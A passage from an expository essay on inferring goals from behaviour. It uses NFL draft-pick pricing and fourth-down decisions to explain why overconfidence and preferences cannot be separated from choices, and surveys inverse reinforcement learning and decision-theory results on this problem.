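Massey and Thaler acknowledge that trading down might sacrifice a kind of performance they didn't measure. They argue that such performance would have to be very rare and closely tied to draft order, and they report little evidence of this. Brill and Wyner's model describes such a case, but because only eight players are above the threshold, its estimates for individual picks depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

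Massey and Thaler's data give the star explanation some support. Surplus at the 25th percentile rises by about $48,000 with each later first-round pick, but at the 75th percentile it rises by only $12,000. One in ten first-round seasons brought a surplus of at least $4.3 million, while the same share of second-round seasons brought at least $3.9 million. Early picks look better near the top of the surplus range than on average, but these differences are far smaller than the gap in trade prices.

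### Why overconfidence fits too

Brill and Wyner concede that overconfidence could produce the same price curve. In the earlier scouting example, the right forecasts for players graded 90 and 55 were 70 and 52.5, a difference of 17.5 points. The overconfident team forecast 82 and 54, a difference of 28. It would pay 60% too much to move from the lower-graded player to the higher-graded one, even if it valued every point of performance equally and had no preference for stars.

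Other mistakes would have similar effects. Massey and Thaler mention that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. A team that treats a 2% chance of a superstar as 5% will bid like a team that knows the odds but values superstars two and a half times as much. Teams may also assume their rivals want the same player, and trade up when they could have waited. When many teams bid, the winner is often the one that overrated the player most.

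Regret is harder to classify. A manager may pay extra for a player because he'd hate to pass him over and watch him become a star for another team. If he correctly predicts how bad he'd feel, he hasn't made a mistake about the odds, but the team's owner may not want to spend money to spare him that regret.

The tickets and shirts that exciting players sell don't fully explain the gap. Massey and Thaler point out that teams share merchandise revenue and that fans lose interest in players who don't help the team win. Ticket sales also can't explain why the surplus pattern was nearly the same among offensive linemen, who block for their teammates and attract little attention from fans.

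### Do teams know something?

If teams traded up on private information, the 221 players they got should have outperformed what is typical for their draft position. The players did not detectably do so. This is evidence against private information, but not against a preference for stars, because a team that only wants a better chance of getting a star would accept the normal odds for an early pick.

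Repeated success in the draft would also be evidence of skill, but the sports analyst Paine reports in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft* that teams that drafted well in the past are no more likely to do so again. His *No Team Can Beat the NFL Draft* suggests that teams may all have become so good at scouting that only luck separates them, or that they may be less skilled than they believe. Either explanation fits these results. But if teams are evenly matched, each has little reason to give up extra picks to act on its own opinion of a player.

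### Jobs and the price list

A general manager who fears for his job might take a famous prospect because nobody will blame him for it. If so, managers should give up more for early picks when their jobs are less secure. Massey and Thaler don't test this. They name New England as a successful team that seems to understand the value of trading down, but success also makes jobs safer, so one example can't show whether trading down led to the success or followed from it.

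The Chart could keep prices high even if few managers believed the picks were worth that much. By 2008, the average trade differed from The Chart by only about a fiftieth of the first pick's value. A team that thinks early picks are overpriced has no reason to challenge The Chart when it can sell at the listed price.

But a convention can't explain how the prices became steep, since McCoy took them from earlier trades. It also can't explain why teams trade up. A list price doesn't force them to, so a team that trades up must expect some benefit, whether from the player or from the approval of fans and owners. Massey and Thaler call The Chart both a symptom of biased judgement and a cause of more of it.

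### Caution on fourth down

American football coaches face a similar dispute over a decision with a clearer goal. A team has four plays, called downs, to gain 10 yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball away (a punt), try a field goal for three points, or "go for it" with an ordinary play. If it goes for it and fails, the other team takes over where the play ended.

Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used first-quarter plays from 732 American football games to estimate the value of each field position from the points that teams went on to score. Coaches rarely try for a first down on fourth down instead of kicking, so he used third-down plays to estimate how often they would succeed. He estimated that trying was better than kicking on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them.

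The clearest case is fourth down two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points. A touchdown is worth about seven, and an attempt succeeds about three times in seven, so trying for one also brings three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent with the ball near its own goal line, while a successful field goal lets it receive a kickoff. Going for the touchdown raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points, yet teams kicked all nine times they faced this choice.

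Ordinary caution about points doesn't explain this, because teams that are behind should take more risks to improve their chances of winning. By Romer's estimates, such teams should have gone for it at least 1,147 times, but they did so only 596 times. A coach might dislike seeing his chance of winning fall during the game, but the dislike would have to be strong. With one yard to go near the opponent's 35- to 40-yard line, a punt leaves about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it works 64% of the time, which raises the chance to 57%, and failure lowers it to 47%. To be indifferent between the two, a coach would have to give falls in that chance about three times as much weight as rises.

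Romer leaves open the possibility that coaches, owners or fans want something besides wins, though people often cite these results as proof of a mistake. His proposed test is that better data and analysis should gradually correct a mistake but leave a preference unchanged.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the opposite assumption, that coaches choose optimally, and work out what attitude to risk would explain their choices. In their model, a coach compares options by a particular quantile of the possible results. A coach who uses the 0.2 quantile looks at the result each option will beat 80% of the time and picks the option for which that result is best. Lower quantiles favour punting over going for it.

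Using plays from 2014 to 2022, they found that coaches behave as if they look at fairly low quantiles. The best-fitting quantiles were 0.41 to 0.43 in the opponent's half of the field. In a team's own half, almost any quantile from 0.02 to 0.40 fitted equally well. The fitted rules matched about 85% of decisions.

Such a result needs careful interpretation, as one of their checks shows. They applied the method to the recommendations of a computer model that always maximises the chance of winning. These recommendations also appeared more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half, although the model's goal was the same everywhere. They suggest that this may come partly from bias in the data, since better teams reach the opponent's half more often. Some of the difference they found among coaches may come from the same bias.

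They also found that coaches became more willing to take risks between 2014 and 2022. By Romer's test, this suggests that coaches had been making a mistake and are slowly correcting it. But they could also have become less afraid of losing their jobs. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who called breaking with other coaches on fourth down "a risky career move". Doing so becomes less risky as more coaches do it. Draft prices also flattened between 1983 and 2008, and that change could have either explanation too.

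Coaches seem too cautious on fourth down, while general managers give up extra for the draft picks with the widest range of outcomes. A general taste for risk can't easily explain both. Fear of blame might, since kicking and drafting a famous prospect are both conventional choices, but coaches and general managers are often different people with different worries.

The table lists what would favour each explanation of draft prices.

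| Explanation | Observation that would favour it | Has anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Teams' forecasts for top prospects, recorded before the draft, prove too extreme | Partly. Massey and Thaler report that scouts predict too many exceptional careers, but give no figures. |
| A goal that prizes rare stars | Evidence from wins or championships, and not from draft prices, shows that stars are worth what teams pay | Brill and Wyner's fit doesn't supply it, because they chose the threshold to match the prices. |
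| Private information | Players whom teams trade up for do better than others chosen at the same point | Massey and Thaler looked and found no detectable advantage. |
| Job protection | The same manager pays more for early picks when his job is less secure | Massey and Thaler don't test it. |
| Price convention | Teams trade at The Chart's prices even when their own estimates differ | Partly. Trades stay close to The Chart, and executives describe falling back on it, but this doesn't explain the original prices. |

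## What choices alone cannot show

Suppose an early pick has a 20% chance of being a star, a 40% chance of being a solid player, and is otherwise a bust worth nothing. Another team offers two later picks for it, each with an 8% chance of being a star and a 35% chance of being a solid player. If a star is worth 3 units and a solid player 1, the early pick is worth 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.00. The two later picks are worth 2 × (0.08 × 3 + 0.35 × 1) = 1.18, so the team should trade down.

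But the team keeps the early pick, and an outsider can't tell why from the refusal alone. The team may be overconfident and think the player it likes has a 35% chance of becoming a star, so that keeping the pick looks better, 1.45 to 1.18. Or it may know the odds and value a star at 10 units, so that keeping the pick is better, 2.4 to 2.3.

Mixtures of the two explanations also work. If the team gives the early prospect a chance p of becoming a star and values a star at v, it keeps the pick whenever

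p × v + 0.40 > 0.16 × v + 0.70

v must be above 7.5 at the true chance of 0.20, but only above about 4.3 at 0.23, so slight overconfidence and a moderate liking for stars are together enough.

Watching the team respond to more offers helps only up to a point. Suppose the other team adds a late pick with a 10% chance of a solid player and no chance of a star, and the team accepts. If the team knows the true odds, it must value a star at between 7.5 and 10 units. But suppose it thinks every prospect is twice as likely to become a star as he really is, so it puts the chances at 40% for the early pick and 16% for each of the two later ones. Then the same two answers imply that it values a star at between 3.75 and 5 units.

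A team's answers to more offers involving these picks would not show whether it is overconfident or places a high value on stars. A team that knows each pick's chance of becoming a star and values a star at 9 units puts the same value on each pick as a team that believes the chance is twice as high and values a star at 4.5 units. The two teams would give the same answer to every offer, and under the noisy-choice formula they would accept each offer with the same probability.

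### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this. They describe behaviour by a policy, a rule that gives the expert's action in every possible situation. A football team's policy would be an enormous table with an entry for every combination of available players and trade offers.

They give the learner advantages that no real learner has. It knows the whole policy, including the entries for situations that never come up, and it knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. The expert never acts at random. A reward can be any table that gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner can be any function that turns a reward into a policy. Their theorem is:

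For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any policy π is consistent with any reward R, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. A team's choices are therefore consistent with any goal, including losing every game.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it works only because they put no restriction on the planner. But restricting the planner doesn't guarantee the right answer. Even a planner that always takes the best action can produce any policy, because the reward might be for following that policy. So if rewards can be any table of numbers, a learner who assumes perfect rationality will always find a reward that fits the expert's choices, and a perfect fit is no evidence that the expert was rational.

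Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but this is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. A learner might also see a perfectly rational expert in too few environments to tell two rewards apart, but could fix this by watching the expert in more of them. Adding environments doesn't help when the expert's rationality is unknown, because we can treat them all as one large environment with one large policy, and the planner that ignores the reward still fits.

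A learner who has to act on the inferred reward can do very badly. Regret is the difference between the best achievable result and the result the learner gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the learner adopts, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the learner must either keep a pick or trade it, and the reward could be 1 for keeping and −1 for trading, or the other way round. If it keeps the pick, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin to decide, its average result is 0 and its regret is 1, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

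### Preferring the simpler explanation

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and scientists normally deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They construct three:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest reward |
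| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follow the policy regardless |

If the team that kept its early pick is fully rational, it wanted only to do exactly what it did. If it is anti-rational, it hated keeping the pick and is as bad as possible at getting what it wants. If it is indifferent, it had no preferences and kept the pick anyway.

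Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of both. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, one short instruction applies the planner to the reward to get the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and these instructions take 100 in total, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The true pair takes at least a million bits, so it can't be more than 100 bits shorter than any of them.

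Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to separate a sensible reward from its opposite. If we negate every number in the true reward and have the true planner reverse the signs before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. But a learner who adopted the negated reward would try to bring about whatever the expert most wanted to avoid.

These results hold only if the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. A language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward would make the true pair the simplest by far, but designing it would require already knowing that pair. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the true pair either, since the indifferent planner can run as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex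 would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not pairs that use one absurd explanation in half of all situations and a different one in the rest.

So far, this shows only that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is much longer, for three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include details like this. Second, people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and even change their minds about it, so choosing one account seems to take information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Third, thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple method.

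These reasons are weaker than the proof. Anything that reproduces human behaviour will be complicated, so complexity counts against the true explanation only if it is longer than the alternatives. It could contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to produce it. For example, a formula that generates a long table of numbers can also extend the table, yet it may still be the table's shortest description. Similarly, if human behaviour comes from goals and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour.

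In that case, a small difference in length could matter. Armstrong and Mindermann treat small differences as ties, but a common version of the simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. If the true explanation were 10 bits shorter, that version would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Whether simplicity fails completely therefore depends on their conjecture.

For the draft, neither of the main explanations is absurd, and a preference for simplicity may favour one for a bad reason. A learner that already has the true odds needs only one more number to describe a team that loves stars, which is the value the team places on a star. To describe an overconfident team, it also needs the team's mistaken estimate of its chances. A learner that prefers simpler explanations would therefore lean towards a love of stars even if every team in the league were overconfident.

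### Probability times utility

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the expert to be irrational in any way. Decades earlier, decision theorists had found that even a perfectly consistent person's beliefs and values can be impossible to separate from choices alone.

In the standard theory, a person is uncertain which of several possible situations, called states, will turn out to be the real one. She gives each state s a probability p(s) and each payoff x a utility u(x), and she values an option by its expected utility:

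value of an option = the sum over all states of p(s) × u(what the option pays in s)

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices obey certain rules, she acts as if she had one particular set of probabilities. The result requires that a payoff has the same utility in every state, and her choices can't confirm that it does, so an observer can't work out her beliefs from her bets alone.

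Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she gets $100 if it rains tomorrow or $100 if it stays dry. She may think rain has a 50% chance, which is the usual conclusion, and find money equally useful in either weather. Or she may think rain has a one-in-three chance and find money twice as useful on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. The two offers are then worth the same to her, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

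Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this is always possible. Replace the probabilities p with any other probabilities q, and multiply the utility of every payoff in state s by p(s)/q(s). In each state, the new product is

q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x) = p(s) × u(x)

Choices fix only the product of probability and utility in each state. If we multiply a state's probability by some factor and divide its utilities by the same factor, the product is unchanged, and so is the value of every option. As long as no state has zero probability, the new beliefs and utilities fit every choice as well as the old ones did, and the choices still obey all of Savage's rules. For the same reason, doubling the chance of a star and halving his value leaves the choices unchanged.

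This became a practical problem for economists who studied insurance on things that money can't replace, such as health and heirlooms. A payout may be worth more or less to someone who is ill than to someone who is well. According to Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs in such cases. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depends on what restrictions on people's behaviour it is reasonable to assume, and proposed a theory that also uses people's preferences in hypothetical cases.

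One of their examples is a football fan who must choose between going to the stadium and watching at home when it might rain. His real choice depends on how likely he thinks rain is. But he could also say how he'd choose if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain, or whether he'd rather sit in the stadium in the rain or at home in sunshine. From enough such answers, an observer can work out his utilities without knowing his own forecast, because the questions supply the probabilities. The observer then divides the products from his real choices by these utilities to get his probabilities. Suppose he minds getting wet at the stadium exactly as much as he minds missing a sunny day there, but in his real choices the risk of getting wet counts only two-thirds as much. Then he must think rain is two-thirds as likely as sunshine, so he gives rain a 40% chance and sunshine 60%.

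The hypothetical answers are new information. Using them also requires assuming that the fan has the same preferences in hypothetical cases as in real ones. Karni and Schmeidler make this an explicit rule, and they admit that it's hard to imagine a real choice between rain at the stadium and sunshine at home.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used a similar rule, which links a person's actual preferences to those she would have under one hypothetical set of probabilities. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the choice of this set is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, whereas the rule that Karni and Schmeidler had designed does.

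*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) also gets unique probabilities, by adopting the convention that a small gain from the person's present wealth is equally useful in every state. These probabilities correctly predict whether a cautious investor will put any money into a risky asset. But they can change when the investor gets richer, and getting richer shouldn't change what someone believes about events such as the weather. Karni and Schmeidler therefore warn that these probabilities need not represent the person's beliefs.

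Choices can also leave open whether someone is glad to have had the choice. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that no amount of choice data can settle which situations are best for people, even if everyone is perfectly rational. A person who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and would be happier if nobody had given her the chance. Similarly, a general manager who drafts a famous prospect for fear of regret may wish he had never held the pick.

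### How to narrow the answer

People nevertheless work out each other's goals all the time. If a friend walks to a café that closed last week, we conclude that she wanted coffee and didn't know about the closure. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people had little trouble allowing for one another's mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people reach similar conclusions about each other, they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. A program could also use them if someone managed to write them down.

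Shared assumptions can rule out some explanations, though agreement doesn't prove those assumptions right. Nearly everyone would accept that football teams want to win, which is enough to reject the anti-rational explanation and the reversed reward. But it doesn't settle the dispute over draft prices, because overconfidence and a love of stars are both ordinary human traits. Researchers who share all the usual assumptions about people still disagree about the prices.

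Some researchers hope to restrict the possible planners with a stronger assumption, that people make good use of limited thinking power. Many apparent biases might then be sensible shortcuts for the world in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely hard to carry out. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for.

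Many rewards fit the same behaviour even when the learner knows both the planner and the policy exactly, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the draft example, a team that knows the odds and keeps the early pick could value a star at any amount above 7.5. A common way to handle this is to treat every reward within some range as equally likely before looking at the choices. Lazzati and Metelli show that this assumption, which may look neutral, makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour from the start. If the learner treats every star value from 0 to 10 as equally likely, then before seeing any choices it gives a team that knows the odds a 75% chance of trading down.

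Observing how an expert reasons would add information to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he's unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to assume we knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

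Watching people in more situations also adds information, especially if they can change the odds. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This changes her chance of dying, so her choice reflects how she compares the two sets of odds. Baccelli shows that such choices can identify a person's beliefs if she has at least as many sufficiently different ways of shifting the odds as there are states. The result assumes that the way a payoff's value depends on the state is the same whichever option she picks, and choices can't test this assumption.

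Schwarzer and colleagues train a program on examples of behaviour for which they know the reward. The program learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, even when the behaviour contains mistakes, without first building a model of how people act on their goals. The known rewards add information that the choices do not contain. The method also assumes that people behave the same way when the program does not know the reward. For the draft, the analyst would need cases in which a team's goal was clear, and would have to assume that teams misjudge players the same way on draft day.

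A well-chosen assumption can turn choices into evidence about beliefs. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the value of money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. They imagine a woman who has just seen three heads in a row and prefers a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. At fair odds, the bet she chose is worth $102.50 on average, and the one she turned down is worth $105. If each extra dollar matters equally to her, she must think the chance of heads is below about 46%. She is committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

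Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to interpret other choices. After three heads, the same woman prefers a gamble that pays 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to one that pays 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. She thinks tails is likely, so she must like oranges more than apples and be giving up some fruit for what she sees as a better chance of oranges. If we assumed she believed the odds were fair, her choice would look perverse, because the other gamble offers more of both fruits with the same chances.

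One could insist that she makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that no choice could refute this, but they prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it predicts what she will do in other cases. They also assume that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. That assumption is easy to accept for coins but less safe for football players. A general manager whose first-round pick flops may lose his job, and then he would need the money more. He might therefore bet against his own player as insurance, and an observer who ignored this would underestimate his confidence in the player.

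## Writing overconfidence into the model of the expert

If teams may be overconfident, a learner can include overconfidence in its model of how they choose, then look for the values that would lead an overconfident team to make the trades it made. The learner still has to find out how overconfident the teams are, because their choices fit many combinations of beliefs and values. But ignoring overconfidence can also cause errors in the inferred values, and a simple model with invented numbers shows how large those errors can be.

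### One number for overconfidence

Let a prospect's quality be the difference between his true ability and the average prospect's, in units that give quality a variance of 1. A scout gives him a grade equal to his quality plus an error with variance s. The best forecast of his quality is then k × grade, where the evidence weight is

k = 1 / (1 + s)

An overconfident scout thinks the errors are smaller than they are and uses a larger weight, K. If w is the value that the team places on one unit of quality, the extra amount it will pay for this prospect over an average one is

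extra price = w × K × grade

A learner that sees the prices and grades can work out w × K, but not w or K separately. If it assumes the team is calibrated, it divides by k and infers that a unit of quality is worth w × K / k.

Suppose the errors have a variance of 3, so k is 0.25, but scouts believe the variance is 1, so K is 0.5. Prospects with a grade of 4 turn out to be 1 unit better than the average prospect, on average, but the team expects 2 units. If the team values quality at $1 million a unit, it pays an extra $2 million for each of them. The learner's data show an extra $2 million paid for an average gain of 1 unit, so it estimates that the team values quality at $2 million a unit, twice the true figure.

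The learner can fix this by dividing by K instead of k, which gives $1 million. It could estimate k from old grades and the careers that followed, and K from forecasts that scouts recorded before the draft. Even a rough value of K helps. Assuming K is 0.4 gives $1.25 million, and assuming it is 0.8 gives about $0.63 million.

The error can be much larger if the team cares mainly about stars. Suppose it wants only players at least 2.5 units above average, a level that about one prospect in 160 reaches. Any forecast leaves some uncertainty about a player's quality, and overconfident teams underestimate that as well. Here the remaining variance is 0.75, and the team thinks it is 0.5. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the chances of getting a star are:

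| Prospect's grade | True chance | Team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A calibrated team with this goal would pay about 4 times as much for the prospect graded 4 as for the one graded 2, but the overconfident team pays about 14 times as much. A learner who assumes that the team is calibrated can match that ratio only by raising the bar for a star from 2.5 units to about 4.5, a level that about one prospect in 300,000 reaches. When Brill and Wyner fitted their threshold to trade prices, they also assumed that teams know the odds. Overconfidence would push their threshold upward, though the example doesn't show that it is too high.

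### Making the same mistake twice

The team in the earlier example values every unit of quality equally. A system that has learned the wrong value, $2 million a unit, still has to decide what to pay for the prospect graded 4. With an accurate forecast of 1 unit, it pays an extra $2 million, just as the teams do. But a team would probably want the system to use its scouts' forecasts, because scouts know things about individual players that old statistics don't show. The scouts expect 2 units, so the system pays $4 million, four times what the player is worth to the team.

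| | Accurate forecast (1 unit) | Scouts' forecast (2 units) |
|---|---|---|
| True value ($1 million a unit) | $1 million | $2 million |
| Inferred value ($2 million a unit) | $2 million | $4 million |

The scouts' overconfidence now counts twice, once in the value and once in the forecast. In general, the teams overpay by a factor of K/k and the system by (K/k)². If the scouts gave the evidence only 20% too much weight, the teams would pay 20% too much and the system 44% too much.

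To avoid this, the learner should use the scouts' forecasts to infer what the team values, and accurate forecasts to decide what to do. The team pays $2 million for a player from whom it expects 2 units, so it values a unit at $1 million. The player will bring 1 unit on average, so the learner should pay $1 million. If the learner instead used accurate forecasts to infer values and the scouts' forecasts to act, it would value a unit at $2 million, expect 2 units, and pay $4 million, which is four times too much.

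### Why the noise setting can't absorb the error

A learner can't account for overconfidence just by lowering β in the noisy-choice formula, because β changes every comparison by the same factor, while overconfidence distorts only those that depend on uncertain forecasts.

Suppose all players cost the same, each unit of quality is worth 1 to the team, and β is 1. If the team chooses between two veterans whose qualities are known to be 2 and 1, it takes the better one 73% of the time. If it chooses between a veteran of quality 2 and the prospect graded 4, it takes each half the time, because it expects 2 units from both. A learner that uses the accurate forecast values the prospect at only 1 unit. It can fit the even split only by setting β to 0, which means the team chooses at random, and then it can't fit the 73%. If its data contain both kinds of choice equally often, the best-fitting β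 is about 0.47. The learner then predicts that the team takes the better veteran 62% of the time and the prospect 38% of the time, when the actual rates are 73% and 50%.

When a team chooses between two equally uncertain prospects, β can fully account for the team's overconfidence, because doubling β has the same effect on those choices as doubling the evidence weight. The learner still ranks the prospects correctly. It goes wrong when it compares a prospect with a more certain option, such as a veteran. If its reward function can treat rookies and veterans differently, it will conclude that the team values a unit of quality twice as much in a rookie as in a veteran. This apparent preference for youth fits every choice perfectly.

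*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person who followed the noisy-choice formula exactly would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly. The formula adds randomness to the choice but does not allow for mistaken estimates.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation. This could describe a team that chooses carefully in the first round and carelessly in the last. But in any one situation, the formula still gives the team at most a 50% chance of picking the worse of two options.

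Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. They trained reward models on data in which three comparisons favoured a biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. With a fixed β, the formula fits that ratio by scoring the biased answer higher by ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 points at a β of 1 and 11 points at a β of 0.1. Changing β changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher. On the larger of their two datasets, language models trained with these rewards gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time at every fixed β they tried. The figure rose to 67.6% when they had another language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the choices it rated more likely to be biased.

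Lowering β makes the learner give less weight to a biased choice, whereas dividing by K corrects the choice. If every team is overconfident about every early pick, a learner that discounts biased choices will have hardly anything left to learn from.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of a choice its own β, because people attend to some features more than others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the person nearby. In this model, overconfidence would be a β for rookies' quality that is twice the β for veterans' quality. Each feature affects the choice through the product of its β and its value, so the two are as hard to separate as K and w. To get around this, the robot tells people which features to concentrate on when they compare two options, which gives it grounds for assuming what β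 is.

### Models with a specific mistake built in

Economists' models of choice already allow for mistaken beliefs. As Rawat and Rust describe them, the analyst tries to infer from behaviour how patient people are, what they value, and what they think will follow from each action. A learner can therefore keep the noisy-choice formula and change the beliefs that go into it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. In their model, the expected value of an action depends on the person's own beliefs about the world, and a delayed reward counts for only a fraction of its full value:

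fraction = 1 / (1 + impatience × delay)

If a person's impatience parameter is 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same amounts are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Some people in the model foresee this change and some don't.

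The learner starts with a range of possible values, beliefs, levels of impatience and levels of noise. It gives each combination a probability proportional to its starting probability times the probability that an expert with that combination would have acted as observed.

They tested the model on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one test, a character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided the doughnuts. A learner that ignores temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Their learner assigned a 59% probability to his preferring the café, because someone who wasn't tempted would have had no reason to make the detour.

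Of the 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed that he prefers the café, which is hardly different from an even split given the 7-point margin of error. Agreement with people is the only test available here, since nobody can say what an imaginary character wants. The 59% also depends on the learner's starting assumptions, and it rises if the learner assumes random behaviour is less likely.

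In another case, closer to the draft, a character walks towards a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café. If he probably thought the shop was open, he must like noodles a lot, but if he knew it was closed, the walk shows nothing about whether he likes them. The learner keeps both possibilities open, as it would with a team that might be overconfident or love stars.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, looked at mistaken beliefs about what one's own actions do. Someone who keeps crashing a spacecraft in a video game probably wants to land it but misjudges how it moves. For each action a, they put this value into the noisy-choice formula:

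Q(a) = the average of (reward now + discounted value of what follows) over the results the person expects from a

The usual approach values each action by averaging over the results that would really occur. Reddy and colleagues instead start with tasks whose rewards are known and find the expectations about what actions will do that make the person's choices most likely. They then use those expectations to infer the reward in a new task. The first step works best with several tasks, because with only one, every action can be explained by saying the person thought it would lead straight to the goal.

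They tested this on a simulated person who used mislabelled buttons to move around a grid, so that pressing "left" might move her down. An ordinary IRL program assumed she knew what the buttons did, and failed to learn what she wanted. When it was given her expectations from the first step, it learned her rewards accurately. Another program that tried to learn rewards and expectations together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

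In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

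This suggests that the program learned something about the players' expectations. But the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. The trials with players tested only whether the help worked. The evidence that the method recovers what people want comes from the simulation, in which Reddy and colleagues chose the rewards themselves.

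People also repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, though B is better. The ordinary noisy-choice model treats each day's choice as independent. If A is 1 unit worse than B, β is 2 and we ignore the third route, the model gives A a 12% chance each day and a 0.02% chance of being chosen four days in a row. It still predicts B on the fifth day.

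Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A person who settles on a slightly worse habit makes one unlikely choice instead of four, and the model predicts that she'll take A again.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal was known, so the models only had to predict what a player would do next. The ordinary noisy-choice model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted almost as well as a program trained on many recordings of other people's games.

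Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the noisy-choice model can't predict what people do when their goal is known, it can't recover an unknown goal from their behaviour. They leave it to others to test whether their own model can. In the draft, their model would at least keep the learner from treating a thousand similar trades as a thousand independent pieces of evidence. But it doesn't assume that teams tend to err in the same direction. If they all give up too much for early picks, a reward that places a high value on stars would still explain their trades better than a habit that loses them games.

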